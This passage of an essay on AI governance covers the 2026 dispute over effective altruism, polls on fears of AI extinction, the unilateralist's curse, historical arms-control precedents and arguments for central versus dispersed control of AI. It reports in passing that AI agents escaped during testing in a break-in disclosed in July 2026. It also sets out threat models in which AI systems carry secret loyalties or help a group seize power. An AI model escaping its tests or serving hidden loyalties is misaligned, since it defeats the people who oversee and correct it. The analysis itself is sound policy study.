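Berlin and Weyl would recognise much of this argument, but the comparison with Lenin fails in one important respect. Lenin's party seized the state and banned its rivals, whereas the employees who signed the letter asked an elected government to act, and Amodei asked Congress for a law that would bind his own company. Even if a group lobbies for a bad law or spends too much on lobbying, legislators can refuse and voters can replace the legislators.

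Sankar also leaves out that people who decide to build quickly are deciding for everyone too. If a company releases a system that kills people, the victims will not have agreed to the risk, and they could not have opted out of it the way they could decline to use a chatbot. So the objection to a small group choosing for everyone else applies to executives who want to go faster as well as to people who want to slow down. That objection supports putting the choice to the public, and it counts against restrictions only if the public doesn't want them.

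### How effective altruists and The Economist answered

Peter Singer replied in his newsletter on 20 October, arguing that the slogan reveals more about the government than about the movement. He contrasts the lives saved by donations to charities that GiveWell recommends with the administration's cuts to foreign aid, which he says have probably caused hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. He adds that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI might not do what people want, and that the summer's break-ins proved them right. Singer says he is not a doomer and thinks AI can go well.

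The break-ins support the early warnings that developers might lose control of their systems. They are much weaker evidence that AI will kill everyone, since an agent that escapes from a test may be neither able nor inclined to do so. Singer's comparison with the aid cuts is a fair answer to officials who say the movement neglects people, but it doesn't address Sankar's complaint, because a movement can save many lives and still have too much influence over AI policy.

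Zachary Robinson was more conciliatory. He told AFP, in the article eNCA carried, that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them honestly, and that effective altruists should better explain how they approach hard trade-offs. He welcomed the attention because people had become curious, and said the movement was growing again, pointing to attendance at its New York conference in October. Olvera complains that much of the movement kept quiet while the administration was singling it out, which left its most alarmed members to represent it.

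According to Singer, an October cover of The Economist called effective altruism "this century's biggest idea", and the magazine reported that most people familiar with the movement's tenets support it.

That last finding needs care, because many people who claim to know the movement probably do not. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, a post on the movement's forum, examines a YouGov survey of 1,000 people in which 22% said they were familiar with effective altruism. An earlier survey of 6,130 people found a similar figure, 19%, but after strict checks its organisers estimated that only 2.6% had really heard of it. If so, about six in seven of those who claimed to know the movement were mistaken. The number who know it must have risen after months of headlines. But people who have just learned that effective altruists try to do the most good will naturally approve, and may feel differently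 about the movement's concern for shrimp, digital minds or 10¹⁶ future lives.

### Whether the officials' case is pluralist

Some of what the officials and their allies say resembles value pluralism. In Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026), Thibeau starts from the idea that your daughter's smile is dearer to you than a stranger's, and accuses effective altruists of treating this as an evolutionary defect. A pluralist can agree that loyalty to family and country has a value of its own that no amount of welfare can replace. But a pluralist would add that the needs of strangers also count, and that neither always takes priority when the two conflict. "Americanism, not effective altruism" puts one collective above the others, a ranking that Weyl rejects.

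On power, the officials are further from pluralism. In February the administration punished Anthropic for limiting how the state could use its product, including for mass surveillance. Political pluralists want institutions outside the government that can refuse it. The Pentagon replied that elected leaders should decide how to defend the country, and that nobody elected Anthropic. That is a reasonable democratic argument for buying from another supplier, but it does not justify declaring a critic a security risk.

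The administration has also tried to stop US states from setting their own AI rules. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Amodei's plan would leave the states more freedom than Trump wants them to have.

The most pluralist part of the officials' case is their opposition to licensing. Licensing gives a government more power over AI by letting it forbid a company to train a model, and strict rules can protect large companies from new competitors. Accelerationists make this argument consistently when they defend a company's freedom to refuse the government as well as its freedom to build AI. In February, the officials opposed a company's freedom to refuse.

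People can also reject effective altruism without supporting the administration. Gyauch-Lewis and Williams both attacked the movement that autumn with arguments that do not rely on national power.

### How many people share the worry

Polls from 2026 strongly suggest that fear of AI extends far beyond effective altruists. From 13 to 15 September, just after Amodei's appeal, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 US adults for Politico how likely advanced AI was to eventually destroy humanity. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, which add up to the widely quoted 63%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

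People can interpret "moderate" differently. One person might use it for a 30% chance and another for 2%, which most people would consider moderate if the outcome were the end of humanity. The share who saw a significant risk or worse was 37%. Most voters for both candidates in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, including 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September, used different wording. It asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and found that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, and 25% not so concerned or not concerned at all. People can be concerned about something they think unlikely, so the combined 73% who were very or somewhat concerned is not an estimate of how many expect a catastrophe.

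The number is much lower when a poll asks about likelihood. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) polled 3,008 registered voters, and 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction. Interviews ended on 3 June, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in and three months before the September warnings, so the fear was already common before the campaign that Wang describes.

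Forlini writes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since officials began attacking effective altruists. She relies mainly on the Politico poll, and a single poll cannot show a trend. People had also just heard several heads of AI companies ask for a slowdown, so nobody can tell how much the attacks contributed. In Quinnipiac's September poll, which asked a related question, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

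Many people fear AI but don't trust those who warn about it. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who talk of extinction mean it, while 26% thought they were advertising their products. Yet 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in those leaders. Many people also distrust politicians on AI. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. About four in ten trusted neither party on AI, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Sankar is right that Americans do not want a few insiders to settle the matter, but the public's distrust extends to people on his side.

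### Worry is not the same as priority

Effective altruists who work on existential risk believe the danger is real and rank it above almost everything else. Most of the public does not share that ranking. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two. About 2% thought extinction likely and did put AI there, or roughly one in 13 of those who thought extinction likely.

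Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger will stay theoretical to voters until it affects their own lives. Many voters may also think that nothing they do would help, and effective altruists themselves rank a problem partly by whether more effort would help. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, mentioned the killer robots of the *Terminator* films but said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His first concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

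Other answers show the same mixture. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China, the administration's main reason for opposing a slowdown. Among Quinnipiac's respondents, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. People in the first group might want limits on governments and companies at least as much as research on controlling a superintelligence.

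People agree much more about modest restrictions. Eighty-six percent of Quinnipiac's respondents supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development, and 9% were opposed. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, majorities across the political spectrum say the government has done too little about AI.

Support for stopping development depends on which alternatives a poll offers. Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing because AI is already "good enough" and continuing because of its benefits, and they preferred a pause by 48% to 31%. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want slower development but not an end to it.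 Many people who choose a pause when they have two options probably want something closer to Amodei's plan than to the ban proposed by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar. Accepting slower progress in chatbots also doesn't imply a willingness to wear Bostrom's freedom tags.

### How people judge extinction

Poll questions about AI cannot show whether people share the moral theory behind longtermism. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested this more directly in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), using three samples from Britain and the United States with a total of 2,507 participants. Adapting Parfit's comparison, they asked participants to consider three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater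 between the first two outcomes or between the last two.

Parfit considered the second difference far greater. Someone who counts only deaths would conclude the opposite. With eight billion people alive, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is another 1.6 billion, so the first is four times as bad. Most participants agreed with this view. In one sample, fewer than a quarter judged extinction to be uniquely bad, meaning that they considered the second difference greater. That share rose when the experimenters changed the story.

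| What participants considered | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% |
| The same, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 40% |
| A catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 45% |
| 80% or 100% of people become sterile, but nobody dies | 47% |
| If humanity survives, it will go on to a very good future | 77% |

Schubert and his colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and suffering, and more easily notice the loss of a species when nobody dies or when the victims are zebras. Defenders of longtermism can reasonably say that many people move closer to their view once they think about the future. Critics can answer that the last version guarantees a wonderful future, which nobody can do in real life, and that most people remained unconvinced even after the reminder. Either way, the first row supports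 Cremer and Kemp's claim that the field's values are unusual.

Later experiments on population ethics gave more mixed results. Few people hold total utilitarianism as a consistent theory, but many share some of the intuitions behind it. *Population Ethical Intuitions* (2022), by Caviola and other colleagues, reports nine studies with 5,776 participants. People generally thought it good to create a new happy person, which is closer to total utilitarianism than to the view that such a life makes no moral difference. But they also cared about average happiness, and gave suffering more weight than an equal amount of happiness. Some even thought that adding unhappy people to a miserable world improved it if the newcomers were less unhappy than those already there.

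### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

Gebru, AlgorithmWatch and others fear that stories about extinction distract from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout the experiments, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

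This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed amount of worry to divide among the dangers of AI. But the critics' complaint is partly about institutions, which do have fixed budgets. A legislative committee that spends a month on superintelligence has a month less for discrimination in hiring, and a foundation can spend each dollar only once. Reading a few headlines is also different from hearing about extinction every day for years. A full test of the complaint would have to track how legislators, journalists and funders divide their time and money.

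### What the midterm elections showed

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), describes AI as a newly prominent issue that candidates of both parties campaigned on. The candidates talked mostly about lost jobs, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

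Transformer also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups favouring safety rules did well. At the least, supporting regulation did not obviously lose candidates votes, and attacks on "doomers" did not keep their opponents from losing. But campaign groups choose whom to support, so a group that backed more Democrats would have looked successful in a year when Democrats were winning anyway. Trump was deeply unpopular for reasons that had little to do with AI. His net approval in October was minus 26, according to the tracker that Singer cites.

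Transformer considers the new Congress much more likely to pass a strong AI law, but Trump would have to sign it unless two-thirds of both houses voted to override him. The elections also gave Congress little guidance on what such a law should achieve. A voter who feared extinction and one who wanted a lower electricity bill could have chosen the same candidate, but the first might want a limit on AI's capabilities, while the second would be content if data centres paid for their own power.

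## Whether central or dispersed control is safer

A single authority over which AI systems companies may build and release could stop a careless company, but nobody could easily correct its mistakes or prevent it from abusing its power. If many separate groups decide, no one group can impose its errors on the rest, unless the error can't be undone. People who share the same values can still disagree about which arrangement makes catastrophe less likely, because that is a factual question.

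### Permissions and vetoes

Suppose that ten laboratories could each release a dangerous technology, and that each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one releases it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain that this happens even if everyone means well. Whoever has the most optimistic estimate acts, and that estimate tends to be further above the truth in a larger group. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859 and expected them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, and only one of them had to misjudge the risk for the harm to occur.

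In their model, each actor estimates the value of a release with random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If p is the chance that one actor wrongly approves a harmful release, the chance that at least one of *n* actors does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows the results when errors follow a bell curve.

| True harm of the release | 1 actor | 5 actors | 10 actors | 100 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
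| As large as a typical error | 16% | 58% | 82% | Nearly 100% |
| Twice as large | 2% | 11% | 21% | 90% |
| Three times as large | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 13% |

The unilateralist's curse is worst when the harm is modest or hard to see. A few well-meaning laboratories would rarely release something obviously disastrous, but one laboratory among a hundred might. The model leaves out people who want to cause harm, and they are another reason to worry about how many people have access.

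Actors can also reduce the risk without a central authority if they decide together and all follow the decision. If the five actors in the first row held a majority vote and obeyed the result, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 58% to 3%, compared with 16% for a single decision-maker. Actors who cannot consult each other can still reduce the risk by requiring a larger expected benefit before they act. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the extra benefit required should be about half a typical error for two actors and one typical error for four.

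Biologists have shown that voluntary restraint is possible. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its dangers. The moratorium held until scientists agreed on guidelines the next year at a conference at Asilomar in California. It presumably helped that few laboratories could do the work and that many of the researchers knew one another.

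Letting more people approve a technology raises the risk of catastrophe, but letting more people veto it lowers the risk. Suppose any one of five independent safeguards can prevent a catastrophe, and each fails 20% of the time. The probability that all five fail together is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. A single safeguard with a 1% failure rate would fail about thirty times as often.

Vetoes also stop useful things. If ten bodies could each block a new vaccine, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, there would be a 40% chance that nobody got it. A veto can block safety measures too, as when one permanent member of the UN Security Council stops a resolution that the others support.

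Bostrom and colleagues admit that the historical record may not support their advice. Many people who now look admirable acted against the judgement of their peers, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply, emphasises this admission. Such cases are a good reason to protect dissidents and whistleblowers, whose mistakes other people can usually answer or correct, but a weaker reason to let each laboratory decide for itself whether to release a virus.

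### When failures have a common cause

Both calculations assume that failures are independent. Suppose the five safeguards run on the same software, which has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that disables all of them. Even if each safeguard still fails 20% of the time overall, the chance that all five fail together rises from 0.03% to 5%. Adding a sixth safeguard that uses the same software would hardly help. Five regulators who all rely on one company's tests, or whom the same president can fire at will, also give little more protection than one.

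Letting each laboratory decide for itself whether to release a product is less dangerous when the laboratories tend to make the same mistakes. If the ten laboratories all used the same evidence and always made the same mistake, the chance of a release would fall from 40% to 5%, the same as for one laboratory. But laboratories in a race can make each other's mistakes more likely, because once one releases a risky product, the others have a reason to follow.

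The number of decision-makers is a weak guide to safety by itself. Separate bodies add safety if they can say no and have different staff, funding and methods. Weyl gives more weight to agreement between people who usually disagree, which is useful here because such people are less likely to overlook the same danger.

### Nuclear weapons

In 1946 the United States proposed a single world body, the Atomic Development Authority, with a worldwide monopoly over most of the important work in atomic energy, including the materials and plants needed to make bombs. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, added that violators should face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet Union replied that countries should ban the bomb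 first and discuss enforcement afterwards, and neither side gave way.

At the end of the year, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the vote was not enough, because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

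The authority never existed, so the case can teach us something about how hard it is to create a world monopoly, but not whether one would have been safe. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think the plan would have failed for several reasons, including mistrust and conflicting interests around the world, any of which might have been enough. They also warn against drawing firm conclusions from a single case. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that compare nuclear technology with AI. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, argues that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. A country behind in AI could make the same objection to a proposal to freeze development today.

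The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, was less ambitious than the 1946 plan. It let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, and the other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections. A history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant, notes that the experts behind that plan doubted inspection could be the main means of control, but the International Atomic Energy Agency now relies on it. Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

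In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later, only nine do, and South Africa has dismantled the few it built. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because bombs are expensive and many countries relied on American protection instead. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left. Inspectors, alliances and groups of exporting countries, rather than one central authority, each helped limit the spread. They could do this because plutonium and enriched uranium are fairly easy to track. Limiting the number of nuclear powers did not remove the danger, since any of the nine could still start a nuclear war.

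### Biological weapons and the ozone layer

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was responsible for administering the treaty with Britain and the United States, yet it secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

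The Soviet biological weapons programme is strong evidence that a ban without inspection will not stop a determined government. Inspectors might not have found the weapons either, because a vaccine factory uses much of the same equipment as a weapons plant. But the case doesn't favour central power, since the lack of a free press, independent courts and opposition parties helped the Soviet state hide such an enormous programme for so long.

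The Montreal Protocol was far more successful. In 1987 governments agreed to reduce the use of CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls. In a 2022 assessment for the United Nations, scientists expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040.

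The world phased out CFCs without a central enforcer. National governments made and enforced the rules, a common fund helped poorer countries pay for the transition, and treaty members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell again.

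The Montreal Protocol had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. A few companies made most CFCs and were able to develop substitutes. Cheating could save a manufacturer money but not give a country power over its rivals. A government that gave up advanced AI while another secretly continued might fear for its survival.

### Ostrom on polycentric governance

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people cooperate without a central enforcer. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users managed successfully, sometimes for centuries. In the cases that lasted, people knew who belonged to the group, most users could help change the rules, monitors answered to the users, and penalties for a first offence were usually small. Ostrom won a Nobel prize for this work in 2009. She then applied similar ideas to climate change.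 She argued that cities, regions and countries should not wait for one global treaty, because they could try different policies and learn from each other. She accepted that some places would leave the effort to others, and that polluting businesses might move to places with weaker rules.

She did not think smaller was always better. In a polycentric system, local bodies handle local problems and larger ones handle problems that cross borders. The Montreal Protocol fits this description fairly well, since it sets common limits for all countries and gives each a good deal of choice about how to meet them.

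The groups studied in *Governing the Commons* had between about 50 and 15,000 members. They could often see what their neighbours took, and they could survive a bad season and change the rules for the next one. People who experiment with dangerous technology may not get a second try. Polycentric governance is therefore a good way to find out how schools or hospitals should use AI, since cities can learn from each other's mistakes, but a bad way to decide whether to release an engineered virus if a single permissive government can allow it. Overlapping authorities add safety in that case only if each of them can stop the release.

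### How concentrated AI could help someone seize power

People who seize power have always needed others to carry out their orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers and officials. They describe three ways in which this could happen:

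- A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems loyal to that leader alone.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that other institutions, including the armed forces, then adopt.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

People who warn that AI could be used to stage a coup want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with one, let outsiders check the systems for secret loyalties, and share the most powerful capabilities with several institutions. Nobody has yet carried out a coup this way, so their evidence is mostly about how past coups worked and what AI may soon be able to do. But their argument applies especially to proposals for a single AI project, because one organisation would control the strongest AI and nobody else would have anything comparable to resist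 it with. A successful coup could also lead to lock-in, since the new rulers would not need to keep human supporters happy.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* weighs the danger of concentrated power against the benefits of merging the Western projects. A single project would end the race between Western companies. It could also spend more on protecting its secrets, though it might provoke larger and earlier attacks. Forethought finds the overall effect very unclear, but tentatively guesses that centralising would be bad because it would concentrate power.

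Some invented figures show why it is hard to be more definite. Suppose five projects each have a 3% chance of losing control of their AI. If these chances are independent, the risk that at least one will do so is about 14%, compared with 3% for a single project. If a permanent dictatorship would be as bad as losing control, merging the projects is safer only if it raises the chance of dictatorship by less than about 11 percentage points. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely. The 14% is also uncertain, since racing could make each project more careless, while projects that used the same methods would tend to fail together.

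### Resilience or restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should concentrate on making society resilient instead of trying to keep powerful AI in few hands. They think restriction creates single points of failure. If thousands of products depend on the same model, an attacker who finds one flaw can exploit them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If a country relies mainly on keeping a model secret, it will be badly prepared when someone leaks it.

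Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen defences where attacks would do damage. They recommend early-warning systems, whistleblower protection, and more help for people who defend computer networks. They also favour open models and several competing regulators. Their reasons are partly moral, because they want policymakers to adopt value pluralism and avoid restricting freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

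They admit that open models and competing regulators could make a superintelligence harder to control. They accept this risk for now because they consider catastrophic loss of control speculative, meaning that the true risk might be zero. One of their reasons is that an AI system would have to behave well in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. The break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 is a problem for this argument, because the agents escaped during testing, before anyone had decided to trust them. It shows that systems can do harm before they have passed the tests, although it does not prove that a catastrophe is likely.

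Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang are less optimistic about defence. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers usually have the advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure. A new virus can spread long before anyone has a cure, and power stations and waterworks often run old software that their owners cannot easily update. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more, and restrict it if it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe. They want governments to track advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium, and to agree that nobody may publish a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

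Although they favour restriction, Hendrycks and colleagues reject a single controlling project. They expect that if the United States tried to build superintelligence to dominate the world, China would act before it succeeded. They think the great powers can deter one another by threatening to sabotage any such attempt, first through spying and hacking and, as a last resort, by attacking data centres with missiles. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

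This kind of deterrence gives each great power a veto over its rivals' most dangerous projects, but it is subject to a version of the unilateralist's curse. If three rivals each have a 5% chance of mistaking a harmless data centre for a bid to rule the world, there is a 14% chance that at least one of them attacks it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections to prevent such mistakes, and remote sites for data centres so that an attack would kill fewer people. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and other saboteurs, the threat of missiles would be the only deterrent left, and using them could start a nuclear war.

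Advocates of central control and advocates of dispersed control both support screening DNA orders and strengthening hospitals, power grids and other weak targets. They disagree mainly about whether defenders can keep up with attackers and how long anyone can restrict access to powerful AI.

### Open-weight models

How long restriction can last depends heavily on open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can download, change and run it. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall copies they have already downloaded.

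A regulator in one country has little power over what developers elsewhere publish. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If so, a government that tries to keep a dangerous ability from the public can delay its spread by a few months at most.

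A government would have to restrict open-weight models, and perhaps public access to the strongest closed ones, to keep such abilities from the public for longer. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that the government's powers would keep growing as AI improved. They compare such restrictions with US limits on encryption software, which officials feared would help criminals. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed those limits, and online banking now relies on encryption. The comparison is weaker for a model with the skills of an expert virologist, because such a model could help someone start a pandemic, whereas encryption mainly protects people.

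Controls on chips may slow developers of such models. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, which may help it keep its lead, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these controls do far less to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. Inspectors can track uranium for decades, but chip controls weaken as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given level of ability. Even a short delay can be useful if defenders get the new model first and use the time to repair their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this argument for testing models before release, though they doubt that governments will use the time well. Resilience requires many agencies to work together, which they say the US government does badly.

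Open weights matter less for some dangers than for others. A terrorist who wanted help with a virus might need only one copy of a capable model. Someone who wanted to replace an army's staff or automate a research laboratory would need to run a huge number of copies, which takes large data centres that are hard to hide. A central authority could therefore monitor the biggest projects long after it had lost control over what individuals can download.

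### Which features favour which arrangement

No arrangement is safest for every technology. Four features matter most.

| Feature | Central control is safer if | Dispersed control is safer if |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredients | They are scarce and easy to track, like enriched uranium | They are cheap or anyone can copy them |
| Attack and defence | Attackers have a lasting advantage | Defenders benefit at least as much from access |
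| Mistakes | One mistake could be irreversible | People can notice mistakes and correct them |
| Power | Controlling the technology gives little power over other people | Whoever controls it could dominate everyone else |

Made-to-order DNA has most of the features that favour central rules. Most customers still buy from specialised companies, one dangerous order could start a pandemic, and an agency that screens orders gains hardly any power over anyone. Everyday uses of AI, such as tutoring or translation, mostly have the opposite features, since many people can provide them and users can switch services if one works badly.

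The most advanced AI is a difficult case because there are reasons both for and against central control. The case for binding limits is strong because chips are scarce, large data centres are visible, and losing control could be irreversible. But whoever enforced those limits might be able to dominate everyone else. The calculations on permissions and vetoes suggest a compromise in which no developer may go ahead alone and any of several independent bodies can stop a dangerous project. Buterin's proposal that three international bodies approve AI chips every week has this structure. It would sometimes block useful work, and would fail if one government came to control all three bodies or a major power refused to take part.

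Bostrom designed his Panopticon for a harder case, in which people could make a weapon from common materials. A central authority would then have no scarce ingredient to track, so it would have to watch people instead. The other cases require much less surveillance, so a government that proposes to monitor everyone should first have to show that it could not control the danger more narrowly through a scarce material, supplier or machine.
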